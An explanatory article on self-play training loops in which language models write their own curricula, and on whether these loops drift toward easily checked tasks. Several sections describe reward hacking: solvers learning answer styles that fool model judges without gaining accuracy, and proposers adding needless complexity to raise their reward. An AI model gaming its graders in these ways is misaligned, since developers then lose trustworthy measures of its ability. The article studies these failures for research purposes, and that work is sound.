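# Drift of self-generated curricula toward easily verified tasks

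## What is a self-generated curriculum, and what makes a task checkable?

A self-generated curriculum is a stream of training tasks that a language model, or a copy of it, writes for its own training. Language models first learn by predicting text, and developers then train them further on tasks such as mathematics problems and programming exercises. For most of the field's history, people wrote or collected these tasks, but since 2025 several research groups have had the model write them. The model usually acts as both a *proposer*, which writes tasks, and a *solver*, which attempts them. Training then adjusts both roles based on how the attempts went.

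*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons for having a model generate its own curriculum. Experts may soon be unable to write good problems as fast as training uses them up, and a system that came to exceed human ability might learn little from problems that humans set. AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, is a precedent. It could learn chess by playing against itself because the rules determine who won. Most work with language has no such rules, so training needs another way to decide whether the solver's answer was right. Training that uses only answers that have been checked may concentrate on subjects where checking is easy, such as code and arithmetic, at the expense of work that needs judgment. *Drift* refers to this possible shift, and how likely it is depends on the details of the loop.

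### Verifiers and reward models

In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, each answer receives a score, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. A *verifier* is a procedure that decides whether an answer is correct, for instance by running code or by matching the answer against a reference. Training on a verifier's verdicts is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). In the notation of Zhao and colleagues, each training item is a pair (x, y\*), a question and its correct answer. The model reasons and then gives an answer y. The verifier returns a reward r(y, y\*) without grading the reasoning, and training maximises the average reward.

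A *reward model* is a second model, trained on human preferences between responses, that scores a whole response. It can therefore grade an essay or a letter of condolence, where no reference answer exists. Its score predicts what people would prefer, and a model in training can find responses that score well without being good. Zhao and colleagues cite this weakness as a reason to rely on verifiers.

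Writers use these words differently. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, reserves "verifier" for procedures that are guaranteed to be sound and calls the rest judges. The looser sense given above also includes software tests, which can pass a faulty program.

### One cycle of Absolute Zero

Absolute Zero uses one model for both roles and the programming language Python for the check. The loop starts from a single program, which returns whatever input it receives, and the model writes an initial stock of tasks before any training happens. Each cycle after that begins with the proposer. Its prompt contains six tasks from the stock and asks for a new one unlike them: a Python function, together with one input. Here is a task from the paper, with the variable names shortened:

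```python
def f(nums, target):
    pairs = []
    for i in range(len(nums)):
        for j in range(i + 1, len(nums)):
            if nums[i] * nums[j] == target:
                pairs.append((nums[i], nums[j]))
    return pairs

# input: [2, 3, 5, 7, 10], 10
```

The system runs the function on the input and records the output, which is [(2, 5)], because 2 and 5 are the only two numbers in the list whose product is 10. Python computes the answer, so the proposer doesn't have to state it, and the recorded answer is right even if the proposer would have predicted the wrong output for its own program.

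The solver then receives the function and the input, but not the output, and predicts what the function will return. Python compares the prediction with the recorded output. A match earns 1 point, and a wrong answer in the proper format loses half a point. An answer of [(5, 2)] would be wrong because order inside a pair matters.

In the last step, the training algorithm updates the model. The model receives one reward as solver, for its success on the problems, and a separate reward as proposer, for setting useful ones. Both rewards are used to update the same weights. The algorithm compares each reward only with the average for the same role and the same kind of task.

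Zhao and colleagues' system has three kinds of task. In deduction, the solver predicts a function's output. In abduction, the solver sees the function and the output and must find an input that fits. For the function above, the system would accept the list [2, 5] with a target of 10, even though this isn't the original input, because it runs the function on that input and compares outputs. In induction, the solver sees some input-output pairs and a short description, and must write a function that also works on pairs it has not seen.

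A *gate* is a filter that decides which proposed tasks reach the solver for training. In Absolute Zero, a proposed function passes the gate if it runs without error and returns something, avoids a list of forbidden modules (including those for random numbers and dates), and gives the same output on two separate runs. Zhao and colleagues impose this last condition "to keep the verifier simple", though they grant that programs with an element of chance cover a larger class of behaviour. The need for a simple check therefore narrows the range of tasks before any learning starts. The proposer also has a direct incentive to write tasks that pass, because a proposal that fails the gate counts as a formatting error and receives a penalty of a full point.

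### The learnability reward

A proposer that earned points whenever the solver failed could write impossible problems. If it earned points whenever the solver succeeded, it could write trivial ones. The usual remedy is a *learnability reward*, which pays for tasks that the solver sometimes passes and sometimes fails. Absolute Zero estimates the solver's average success rate s from eight attempts and pays the proposer:

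- 1 − s, if s lies strictly between 0 and 1
- 0, if s = 0 or s = 1

The formula rewards hard tasks more than moderately difficult ones, although Zhao and colleagues describe it as favouring moderate difficulty. A task that the solver gets right once in eight attempts earns 0.875, the maximum, while a task with an even chance of success earns 0.5.

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, put the peak in the middle. Their proposer and solver begin as copies of one model but train separately, and the proposer writes mathematics questions. Its reward is

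1 − 2 |p − ½|

less a penalty for questions that resemble others in the same batch. At p = 50% the formula gives 1, and at 30% or 70% it gives 0.6.

In R-Zero, however, p measures agreement among the solver's answers rather than their correctness. R-Zero runs no code and has no reference answers. Instead, the solver answers each question ten times, the most common answer becomes the label, and p is the share of the ten that match it. If a wrong answer turns up five times in ten and no other answer is as common, the question receives the top reward and the solver then trains toward the mistake.

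R-Zero's filter guards against some of this. From 8,000 candidate questions, it keeps those on which three to seven of the ten answers agree. This removes easy questions and questions whose answers vary so widely that the question is probably ambiguous. When Huang and colleagues turned the filter off for a 4-billion-parameter model, its average mathematics score fell from 49.07 to 47.35, and its average on general reasoning benchmarks fell from 31.15 to 26.69.

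The exact shape of the reward may matter less. Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025), in *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, put a reward that peaks at 50% into the Absolute Zero code and saw final validation accuracy drop by 2%. They concluded that R-Zero's gains must come from other parts of its design. When Zhao and colleagues left the proposer untrained, so that it only followed its prompt, the overall score was 45.4 instead of 46.8. These scores come from small models, and they don't show how much training the proposer changes the mix of tasks, which is what matters for drift.

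### From a sum to a funding decision

A *checkable task* is one whose answers a verifier can grade reliably and with little effort. A *judged task* is open-ended and has no reference answer, so people, or a model standing in for them, have to grade it. Many real tasks fall between the two.

A sum is easy to check because a calculator can quickly redo it and the two answers can be compared exactly. Without a calculator, checking a sum is not much easier than doing it. *Self-Questioning Language Models* (Chen, Prabhudesai and colleagues, 2025) calls the difference in difficulty between producing a right answer and confirming one the generator-verifier gap. For sums this gap is close to zero, and since the paper's system has no calculator, it falls back on a majority vote, as R-Zero does.

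A proof in a proof assistant is similarly easy to check, although it can be far harder to produce. A proof assistant is a program, such as Lean, that accepts a formal argument only if every step follows from the ones before. In their survey, Chen and colleagues rank formal verifiers of this kind highest among evaluators. The remaining weak point is that a person has to make sure the formal statement expresses the intended theorem.

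A function with unit tests (small programs that check its outputs on chosen inputs against expected results) comes slightly further along. The function may be hard to write, but the tests run in moments, so the generator-verifier gap is wide. However, the tests cover only some inputs, so a function can pass them all and still fail on another input. In the self-questioning system, the proposer writes five tests for each programming problem and the solver's reward is the fraction its solution passes, so any error in the tests becomes an error in the reward.

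A program can check only parts of a literature review. It can confirm that the cited papers exist and that quotations match their sources, but not that the review covers the work that matters or weighs conflicting results fairly. Two competent reviewers could write quite different reviews of the same field. A reward based only on the parts a program can check would reward accurate citations and quotations, regardless of the review's coverage or fairness.

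Advice on which research direction to fund is far harder to check than a sum. The outcome may take years to arrive, and it shows only what the funded direction produced, not what the rejected ones would have. Experts disagree in the meantime, so agreement among them is a poor substitute for an answer. The survey adds that part of this problem comes before verification, because someone must first choose what deserves evaluation, and a better verifier does not make that choice.

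The paper also states that training on self-generated data works where answers are checkable, as in code and mathematics, and degrades where they are not. This is an interpretation of a very young literature, most of it from 2026, and some of the pattern could arise because researchers have put much of their effort into subjects with verifiers.

### Three meanings of drift

This last point is itself one kind of drift, which can be called *design drift*: researchers build loops where verifiers exist. It requires no change in any model. Zhao and colleagues say they chose code because it is expressive and verifiable. Huang and colleagues say they chose mathematics as a "convenient and self-contained setting" whose objective answers make voting possible, and that the quality of self-generated data remains hard to ensure in open-ended reasoning. Self-generated curricula have since spread to other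 domains. *LongZero* (2026) lists extensions to games and agents, and *MM-Zero* (2026) adds a third role that writes code to draw pictures for the solver to reason about. *Dr. Zero* (2026) trains models that search for information, but its proposer still has to write verifiable queries.

*Subject drift* is the stronger claim that a proposer free to choose among subjects, such as programming, history and ethics, moves toward programming over the course of training because rewards there are dependable. One reason to expect it is the so-called verifier's law, roughly the claim that the easier a task is to check, the easier it is to train an AI system to do it. None of the three systems described in detail above can show whether subject drift happens, because Absolute Zero's proposer writes only Python, R-Zero's writes only mathematics, and in the self-questioning system of Chen and colleagues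 the prompt fixes the topic in advance. Even a lopsided count of published systems is evidence only of design drift, not of what a proposer would do if it could choose its subject.

*Task drift* happens within a single subject, when the tasks change to suit the check. In one small example, Zhao and colleagues compared programs by their proposer with programs the solver wrote to do the same job, using a standard measure of how hard code is for a reader to follow. The proposer's programs scored 0.27 higher on average, and they conclude that the proposer often makes code look more convoluted. Needless complexity makes the output harder to predict but no harder to verify, so it can raise the proposer's reward without adding anything worth learning. The difference is slight, though, and it is between two roles rather than two moments in training.

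Chae and colleagues sampled 800 output-prediction tasks from different points in a training run and found that the later ones were harder to solve. The learnability reward is meant to have this effect, though some proposers fail in more obvious ways, such as repeating tasks. But the solve rate could fall because the problems are better or because the same problems have more clutter added, and telling which requires looking at the tasks.

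## Why might a training loop come to prefer tasks that are easy to check?

A loop prefers arithmetic, in the only sense that matters here, if arithmetic takes up a growing share of its tasks. The best-known reason to expect this is the verifier's law, which ties ease of training to ease of checking. The AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, states the law and predicts that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. His law covers tasks to the degree that they meet five conditions:

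- Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
- Checking one solution takes a few seconds.
- A checker can handle many solutions at once.
- The verdict tracks the real quality of the solution closely, with little noise.
- The check can rank solutions by how good they are, instead of only passing or failing them.

Wei argues that a network learns most under these conditions because it can take many training steps and each step carries a lot of information. His evidence is that most AI benchmarks have been easy to verify and that AI systems have solved them. He also points out that a benchmark that failed the first four conditions would struggle to become popular. This weakens the evidence, because slow progress can't be distinguished from unrecorded progress on tasks that nobody measures.

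People can make some tasks easier to check. Once someone has written an answer key for a competition problem or a thorough set of tests for a program, checking a solution is trivial. This is harder to do for other tasks, such as Wei's example of a new diet, which takes one sentence to propose and years to evaluate.

In *Verifiability*, a note from November 2025, OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy argues that a model can practise a task only in an environment where it can start again, make many attempts, and have an automated process reward each one. Other skills have to come from imitating examples or from generalisation, where training on other tasks happens to help. Karpathy thinks this is why language models do so well at mathematics and code while creative and strategic work lags. His list of verifiable tasks also includes the amount of time people spend watching videos. A program can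 measure viewing time exactly, but more of it isn't necessarily better for the viewer. Karpathy's test is therefore looser than Wei's, because it requires a score but not agreement that the score measures quality.

Both arguments concern how much a model gains from a given amount of practice, which doesn't by itself explain drift. The verifier's law could hold indefinitely for a curriculum that was always half arithmetic and half essays. For the mix to change, something has to move tasks toward the subjects where practice produces larger gains, and economists have a model of this kind of shift.

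### Paying workers for measurable tasks

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) considers an employer whose worker has several duties, some of them impossible to measure. It begins with a dispute over paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Opponents feared that teachers would stop encouraging curiosity and creative thinking and instead drill the basic skills that standardised exams cover.

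In the simplest case, the worker spends t₁ hours on a measured task and t₂ hours on an unmeasured one. The employer pays a fixed wage β and a commission α on measured output, and the personal cost C of working depends only on total hours. Leaving out a term for the risk of an uncertain income, the worker maximises

αt₁ + β − C(t₁ + t₂)

Moving one hour from the unmeasured task to the measured one adds α to the worker's pay and changes nothing else, so under any positive commission the worker spends no time on the unmeasured task. Holmstrom and Milgrom's first proposition is that if the employer gains nothing without the unmeasured task, the best contract pays no commission. This result assumes that people enjoy work up to a point and don't mind how they divide their hours between tasks. They will therefore put in some hours for a fixed wage and divide them as the employer asks.

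The conclusion holds less strongly when the tasks are less interchangeable. The best commission is lower if effort on one task makes the other harder, and higher if it makes the other easier, because rewarding the measured task then encourages the unmeasured one too.

Much of this applies to a training loop. Training steps are limited, so a step used for arithmetic can't be used for essays. The loop responds to incentives, if anything, more dependably than a worker does, because the algorithm adjusts the weights in whatever direction raises the reward. A model has no obvious counterpart to a worker's dislike of risk, but Holmstrom and Milgrom show that their results don't depend on it.

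Holmstrom and Milgrom's remedy of a fixed wage assumes that a teacher will still teach without incentive pay, and that assumption does not carry over to training. A model that receives the same reward for every answer learns nothing, because the algorithm reinforces an answer only when its reward is above average. A designer therefore can't protect essay criticism by rewarding everything equally. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) draws a milder lesson from Holmstrom and Milgrom's work, that it may be better to weaken the incentive on the measurable task than to make it as strong as possible. Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest giving the easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another. In training, that would mean a separate budget or a separate model for judged tasks.

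It is also unclear whether tasks compete in the way the simple case requires. They compete for training steps, but training on one task may improve skill at another. If practice at programming also improves a model's criticism of essays, a curriculum that drifts toward code might leave the model no worse at that criticism.

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, adapt the economic model to trained AI systems. They replace the worker's cost of effort with a fixed budget and divide the quality of an output into dimensions, only some of which the evaluation covers. A parameter λ, between 0 and 1, expresses how far the evaluation drives the system's behaviour, as opposed to the designer's real aims. If the designer gives a dimension the weight w, its effective weight is:

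- λr + (1 − λ)w, if the evaluation covers it and rewards it with weight r
- (1 − λ)w, if the evaluation doesn't cover it

Wang and Huang prove that an uncovered dimension never receives more effort than the designer would want and usually receives less. For example, suppose there are two dimensions, each with w = 1, and the evaluation covers only one of them, with r = 1. Suppose also that quality grows with the square root of effort and λ is 0.5. The effective weights are then 1 for the covered dimension and 0.5 for the uncovered one, so the system puts 80% of its effort into the first and 20% into the second. The designer would have split the effort equally.

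Much of this result follows directly from the premises that the system responds to its evaluation and that the evaluation leaves something out. The theorem gives the direction of the effect, but its size depends on λ, which someone has to estimate by comparing the system's behaviour with and without evaluation. The theorem also concerns effort within an output, so it supports task drift more directly than subject drift. Employers can rarely tell how a performance measure will respond to each part of a job, but a developer can often compute this for a reward model before deployment.

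Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, applied a similar argument to society in *What failure looks like* (2019), under the heading "You get what you measure". He argues that trial and error works better for persuading people than for helping them work out what is true, and that it can reduce the number of reported crimes without preventing any. Institutions already favour goals they can measure, and Christiano expects machine learning to widen the gap between goals that are easy to measure and those that are hard to measure, because it can search through enormous numbers of strategies. *Critiquing "What failure looks like"*, which objects to the argument, restates this as the claim that the disparity between easy and hard goals is much larger for machine learning models than for people and their institutions. Christiano gives reasons for that claim but no measurement. In a self-generated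 curriculum, his concern would be that essay criticism could keep its full share of the tasks while the solver learned to persuade the judge.

### How a gate changes the mix of subjects

None of these writers describes a proposer, so this small model of one uses invented numbers. The proposer chooses between arithmetic and essay criticism, starting with an equal share of each. At every step, it multiplies each subject's share by exp(0.5 × that subject's mean reward), then rescales the shares to add up to 1. Arithmetic tasks have a mean reward of 0.45. Essay tasks that pass the gate also average 0.45, but only one in nine passes and the rest get 0, so the mean reward for essays is 0.05.

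The difference of 0.4 multiplies the ratio of essays to arithmetic by exp(−0.2), or about 0.82, at each step. Essays fall from 50% of proposals to about 12% after 10 steps and 2% after 20, even though an accepted essay task is worth as much as an arithmetic task. A penalty for rejected tasks makes the fall much faster. If each rejected task lost a full point, as in Absolute Zero, the average reward for essays would be −0.84, and their share would drop to about 13% in three steps.

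A rule of this form is a version of replicator dynamics, the equations biologists use for natural selection, in which a type spreads if its fitness is above average. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) derives related equations for GRPO, a common RLVR algorithm that compares each answer with others to the same prompt. In those equations, change slows sharply as a share approaches zero. If a proposer's choice of subject follows the same pattern, the toy model predicts the right direction but exaggerates how completely essays disappear.

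Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Evolving Curriculum for LLM Reasoning*, built a system that chooses among categories of existing problems by how much the model seems to be learning from them. For a problem with success rate p, the expected learning signal is 2√(p(1 − p)), which is largest at 50%. The system keeps a running average Q of this signal for each category and samples categories in proportion to exp(Q/τ), where a lower τ makes it favour the category with the highest Q more strongly. During training it moved from easier problems to harder ones. All its categories had automatic checks, so the experiment couldn't show a shift away from subjects graded by judgement.

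The design does show how to limit such a shift, though. It samples according to the current averages, so an advantage doesn't accumulate step after step as it does in the toy model. With averages of 0.45 and 0.05, essays would settle at 40% of the tasks at τ = 1 and at 12% at τ = 0.2.

The toy model also assumes that the gate's acceptance rate never changes. In *Search Self-play* (2025), the share of a proposer's questions that passed a validity check rose from almost zero to about half during training. If the acceptance rate for essay tasks rose like that, the drift toward arithmetic would slow. But a proposer might raise that rate by asking easily checked questions, such as how many paragraphs an essay has, and task drift would then replace subject drift.

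### How an unreliable judge slows the solver

Even if the mix of tasks never changes, the solver may learn less from judged tasks. Suppose a judge gives a pass (1) or a fail (0) and flips the correct verdict with probability e. A right answer then gets an average reward of 1 − e, and a wrong answer gets e. The solver learns from the difference, which is 1 − 2e. At e = 0.3, the difference is 0.4, or 40% of what a perfect judge would give.

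Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, prove a more general version. Let R\* be the true reward, ρ₀ the chance that the verifier passes a wrong answer and ρ₁ the chance that it fails a right one. The expected reward is then

(1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁)R\* + ρ₀

The final term, ρ₀, is the same for every answer, so the algorithm removes it by subtracting the average. Suppose half of a curriculum is arithmetic with a perfect check, half is essays judged at e = 0.3, and the tasks are otherwise alike. Essays would then supply 0.4 of every 1.4 units of signal, or 29%.

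GRPO also divides rewards by their standard deviation, but Rad and colleagues' formula shows that this doesn't restore a weak signal. At e = 0.3, the signal is still only 40% of its clean value for a task that the solver truly gets right half the time, and 25% for a task it truly gets right 90% of the time. The 25% figure is lower because the judge's errors make the rewards for that task more variable, so GRPO divides them by a larger standard deviation.

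Rad and colleagues ask whether this weaker signal changes the final outcome. They find that the answer depends on J, the rate at which the judge passes right answers minus the rate at which it passes wrong ones. If verdicts flip at random with probability e, J is 1 − 2e. While J is positive, noise slows learning but doesn't change the final result. At zero, learning stops, and below zero the model gets worse. They found the same boundary when they trained a 3-billion-parameter model on Python tasks with artificial noise. This is reassuring if training can run as long as it needs to, but in a loop with a fixed budget, the model falls behind on the subject it learns more slowly.

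Rule-based checkers make errors too, not just model judges. Cai and colleagues cite a finding that more than 38% of the answers a rule-based mathematics checker marked wrong were right, and that the checker often rejected them because of how they were written. They also cite tests in which model judges accepted between 35% and 66.8% of wrong answers that opened with a promise to solve the problem step by step. The judges' errors aren't random, since a solver can learn to produce the opening that triggers them.

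*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) reports what happens when a solver has that opportunity. A 4-billion-parameter model was trained on a model judge's verdicts and tested on grade-school mathematics problems. The judge's pass rate rose from 0.716 to 0.938, while accuracy stayed at about 0.20. In a control run that instead rewarded matching the known answer, accuracy rose by 0.03 and the gap between the judge's pass rate and accuracy changed by less than 0.01. In a separate audit, a frozen copy of the original judge accepted 65% of the model's wrong answers before the first round of training and 89% after it. J can't exceed 1 minus this rate, so its upper bound fell from 0.35 to 0.11. Assuming a judge with a constant error rate of 0.3 is therefore fairly optimistic.

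Results for code were better in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), which used test suites that naturally let some faulty programs through. Faulty programs didn't become more common in any of its three experimental families, as the theory predicts for a positive J. In one run, though, close to half of the undeserved reward went to programs with real bugs, and these were concentrated on tasks identifiable in advance. With a fixed set of tasks, that may do little harm on average, but a proposer could write more tasks of the same kind.

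### How an unreliable judge rewards the proposer

Noise affects the proposer quite differently. If the solver's true success rate is p and the judge flips each verdict independently, the pass rate that the proposer's reward uses is

q = e + (1 − 2e)p

A learnability reward of 1 − 2|q − ½| is highest when the judge passes half of the solver's answers (q = 0.5). Suppose the solver gets an easy task right 90% of the time (p = 0.9). With a perfect judge, q is 0.9 and the proposer's reward is 0.2. If the judge gives the wrong verdict 30% of the time (e = 0.3), q falls to 0.66 and the reward rises to 0.68. If the judge decides by coin toss, q is 0.5 and the proposer receives the full reward of 1.

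| True success rate | Perfect judge | e = 0.3 | Coin flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (impossible task) | 0 | 0.60 | 1.0 |
| 50% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 90% (easy task) | 0.20 | 0.68 | 1.0 |

The factor 1 − 2e is at work again. The easy task's reward falls 0.8 short of the maximum under a perfect judge, and noise shrinks that shortfall to 40% of its size, or 0.32. So the errors that weaken the solver's signal raise the proposer's reward. (These figures assume an exactly known pass rate. When a loop estimates it from eight attempts, 0.68 becomes about 0.62, the coin flip earns about 0.73, and the perfect judge's 0.2 hardly changes.)

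In another run of the toy model, without the gate and with easy tasks in both subjects, arithmetic earns 0.2 and essays earn 0.68. Bad judging therefore makes the loop drift toward the judged subject, and the essay share climbs from 50% to about 92% after 10 steps.

This effect is limited because noise makes a high reward easier to get but doesn't raise the maximum. A proposer that can write arithmetic problems with a 50% success rate already gets the maximum reward of 1 and gains nothing from an unreliable judge. The pull should be strongest when the solver improves faster than the proposer can find harder problems, because arithmetic then becomes too easy to be rewarded, while tasks judged at random bring the same reward however good the solver becomes.

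Absolute Zero's reward of 1 − s, which *CompassPlay* (2026) describes as a common choice, is weak in a different way, since an unreliable judge can make an impossible task earn almost as much as the best solvable one. With eight attempts per task, the highest expected reward is about 0.65, for a task the solver passes roughly a quarter of the time. A task passed half the time earns only 0.50. An impossible task earns nothing under a perfect judge, but at e = 0.3 it earns 0.64, because the judge passes three wrong answers in ten and the task looks hard but solvable. The learning signal that Chen and colleagues use to pick categories would also be highest if passing were a coin flip.

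Judge errors that the solver can exploit eventually drive the proposer's reward toward zero, because the pass rate approaches 100% once the solver finds a style that the judge nearly always accepts. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* reports a pass rate that rose from 0.716 to 0.938. Under the reward that peaks at 50%, that rise would cut the proposer's reward per task from 0.57 to 0.12. The lower reward would then push the proposer toward other tasks, but the solver would already have learned the style.

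### Which design choices set the direction?

If rejected tasks earn nothing, an essay task's average reward under both a gate and a noisy judge is the acceptance rate multiplied by the reward for an accepted task. With the easy tasks from the last example, essays earn as much as arithmetic on average when the gate accepts 0.2/0.68 of them, or about 29%. A stricter gate moves the loop toward arithmetic, and a laxer one moves it toward badly judged essays. Equal average rewards don't mean that the essay tasks are good.

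What the gate tests matters as well as how strict it is. A gate could run the judge twice on the same answer and reject the task if the verdicts differ, much as Absolute Zero runs each program twice. With enough repeats, this would catch random flips but let consistent mistakes through. R-Zero's filter tests whether the solver's answers agree with one another. If the solver guessed at random on a yes-or-no question, the question would still pass 89% of the time.

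A designer who knows the judge's error rates can correct for them. Cai and colleagues subtract ρ₀ from the observed reward and divide by 1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁, which recovers the true reward on average. Applied to the proposer's pass rate, the same calculation turns 0.66 back into 0.9, which brings the proposer's reward from 0.68 back to 0.2. The correction becomes unstable as the judge approaches random guessing, because the divisor approaches zero, and it can't undo errors that depend on what the solver writes.

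The most important choice may be which average the algorithm compares each proposal's reward with. The toy model in effect compares all subjects with one another, so a subject with a low average reward gets proposed less often. Absolute Zero compares proposals only with others of the same kind. If a loop did this by subject, the average advantage would be zero for both arithmetic and essays, and neither the gate nor the judge's noise would directly shift the mix of subjects. Changes in the shared weights could still shift it indirectly, and the proposer would still learn to favour whichever essay tasks got through the gate and scored well.

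A designer can also fix each subject's share of tasks by having the prompt name the subject, but this doesn't strengthen the signal from a poor judge. At e = 0.3, a loop would need 2.5 essay tasks for every arithmetic task to give the solver the same expected signal from each subject.

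## Do self-play systems move from judged subjects to checkable ones?

Researchers have concentrated self-play on subjects with verifiers, which is design drift. It is less clear whether a proposer that could choose its own subject would also move toward them. Nobody seems to have published an experiment that offered one proposer both checkable and judged subjects and recorded how its mix of subjects changed over training, though the literature is growing so fast that one would be easy to miss. The evidence on subject drift therefore comes from experiments designed for other purposes.

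### Where the published studies are

In *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*, Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026) sorted existing self-play studies by subject. They found that the studies were concentrated in verifiable domains and that unverifiable ones, such as creative writing, were underexplored. They attribute the imbalance to the verifier's law. They don't explain how they searched for studies or decided which to include, so it is hard to know whether another search would find the same imbalance.

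For their survey, Chen, Wang and Qu collected 871 papers through seven groups of queries, added 379 to fill gaps, and released the query strings. They sort papers by what each system improves rather than by subject, so their totals can't confirm the imbalance. They also warn that work inside the leading AI companies is visible only when published, so the mix of subjects there could be quite different.

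Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026) warn in *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* that relying on what is easy to verify produces "jagged intelligence", meaning uneven ability across tasks. They call for work beyond mathematics and code.

### How the grading rule limits the questions

In many systems, the grading method determines the choice of subject. *R-Zero* is a clear case. *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (2026) reprints the prompt for *R-Zero*'s proposer, which asks for a competition problem from any field of mathematics, hard enough that fewer than 30% of advanced high-school students could solve it. The proposer must also give a single final answer in a box.

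R-Zero needs short answers because it labels each question with the most common of ten answers, which a program finds by counting matches. Ten essays on one question would all differ, so the most common answer would have a share of only one in ten. The proposer would then receive a reward of 0.2 out of a possible 1, and R-Zero's filter would discard the question. The same rule excludes proofs, since two correct proofs rarely use the same words.

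In *Self-Questioning Language Models*, Chen and colleagues choose how to check answers based on the subject, using majority voting for three-digit arithmetic and for word problems with linear equations, and unit tests for programming. Even the programming problems are narrow, since each takes a list of whole numbers and returns a number or another list. Accuracy rose from 79% to 95% on multiplication, from 44% to 60% on linear equations, and from 32% to 39% on programming problems.

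Chen and colleagues present voting as a way to extend self-play beyond verifiable domains such as coding. Voting removes the need for an answer key, but it still needs answers that can match. Their proposer gets no reward when every answer is different, so an essay question would bring it even less reward than in R-Zero.

SPICE, a system that writes questions from a collection of documents, can cover more subjects. According to *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025), the source text supervises the solver, while the proposer earns a reward when the solver's responses to a question vary by the right amount. A document about a battle can establish when it took place, but may offer only its author's opinion on whether it was worth fighting. SPICE therefore widens the range of subjects more than the range of question types.

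Other recent systems extend self-play to new tasks but still require the tasks to be checkable. In *Explorer-Zero* (2026), the proposer explores a software environment and writes long tasks for an agent, along with checks that the agent leaves the environment in the right state. *CompassPlay* rewards its proposer for tasks that push the solver's weights in the same direction as a reference set of problems would. In its coding experiments, that set consists of problems with known solutions. This reward produced better results than Absolute Zero's on all eight coding and mathematics benchmarks, but the designer's choice of reference set also determines which subjects the reward favors.

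### Is the field just young?

This concentration may only reflect a new field starting where experiments are easy to run. The dates give this explanation some support. In the survey by Chen and colleagues, 74% of the papers are from 2026. *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (2025), which appeared four months after *Absolute Zero*, already allows the solver's reward to come from either a verifier or a model of human preferences. Two systems from 2026, G-Zero and J-Zero, train on open-ended tasks without any verifier.

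But some self-play methods had used learned reward models before Absolute Zero, and Zhao and colleagues turned to a code executor partly because such models are "prone to hacking". That weakness won't disappear just because the field matures. Experiments on code are also inexpensive largely when a program can do the grading, so their low cost is not really a rival explanation.

The reply can be tested. If the concentration on checkable subjects is a stage, the share of new studies on judged subjects should rise as the field matures. A rise in their number wouldn't be enough, since the whole literature is growing. A useful count would include the studies' dates and the method used to find them.

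### Proposers that don't need a verifier

A proposer can show subject drift only if its reward allows more than one kind of subject. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *G-Zero*, base the reward on hints. The proposer writes a question q and a hint h, and the solver answers the question without seeing the hint. The system then calculates how much less likely that answer would have been with the hint:

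δ = average over the answer's tokens of [log P(token | q) − log P(token | q, h)]

A model produces text one piece, or token, at a time, and each token's probability also depends on the earlier tokens. If every token had probability 0.5 without the hint and 0.25 with it, δ would be log 2, or about 0.69. The proposer's reward is δ minus penalties for long hints and repeated questions, and the solver later trains to favour the answers it gives with a hint.

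Huang and colleagues argue that δ is large only when the question is hard for the solver and the hint supplies something it lacks. This seems right for a mathematics problem with one answer, but less so for a poem about the sea. A hint to write about a shipwreck would make the original poem much less likely, even if that poem was good. If such hints receive high rewards, G-Zero's proposer could drift toward open-ended subjects, the opposite of the usual worry. The solver trains only on the half of the pairs with lower δ, but that filter doesn't change the proposer's reward.

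*J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to a direct test. In its system, one proposer writes tasks from a single instruction, and one reward model scores the solver's answers from 0 to 1. The proposer earns 1 minus the average score, less a penalty for repetition. The system also trains the reward model during the loop, on two kinds of answer pairs, and assumes in advance which answer in each pair is better. It ranks the solver's answer above the proposer's answer to the same task, and an answer assembled from the solver's work on subtasks above one the solver gives in a single attempt.

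Because J-Zero compares all the proposals in a batch with one another, a difference in average reward can change the mix of subjects. If the reward model gave essays an average of 0.7 and mathematics answers 0.4, the proposer would earn 0.3 for essays and 0.6 for mathematics. In the toy model from the previous section, this difference would cut essays from half of all proposals to about 18% in ten steps. The reward model's scale would cause this drop, without either subject becoming easier to check.

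J-Zero's task filter could also change the mix of subjects. It keeps the tasks on which the scores of the solver's answers vary most. If the reward model scored good and bad mathematics answers further apart than good and bad essays, mathematics would take up more of the solver's training, even if the proposer's tasks did not change.

Chu and colleagues report that J-Zero beat its baselines by an average of 4.2 points on benchmarks with checkable answers and 8.0 points on open-ended ones. These scores measure the solver's ability, not the proposer's choice of tasks. Even a record of those choices wouldn't settle whether self-play systems move from judged subjects to checkable ones, because J-Zero grades both kinds of task with the same reward model instead of using a verifier for one and a judge for the other.

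### Equal shares can still have unequal influence

A model can learn mostly from one subject even when its designer fixes how often each subject appears. In reinforcement learning, each task contributes a gradient, which is the direction and size of the change it would make to the model's weights. In *Imbalanced Gradients in RL Post-Training of Multi-Task LLMs*, Wu, Samanta and colleagues (2025) trained models of 3 and 7 billion parameters on four equally sampled tasks with automatic checks: programming, competition mathematics, a number puzzle and questions about financial tables.

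The squared size of the gradient for programming was up to 15 times that for competition mathematics. At that maximum, the gradient itself is about 3.9 times as large, so programming would supply roughly 80% of the combined gradient size in an equal mix of the two. In another experiment, basic arithmetic had squared gradients up to 33 times those of harder mathematics tasks. Wu and colleagues compare this to giving arithmetic a learning rate 5.7 times as high.

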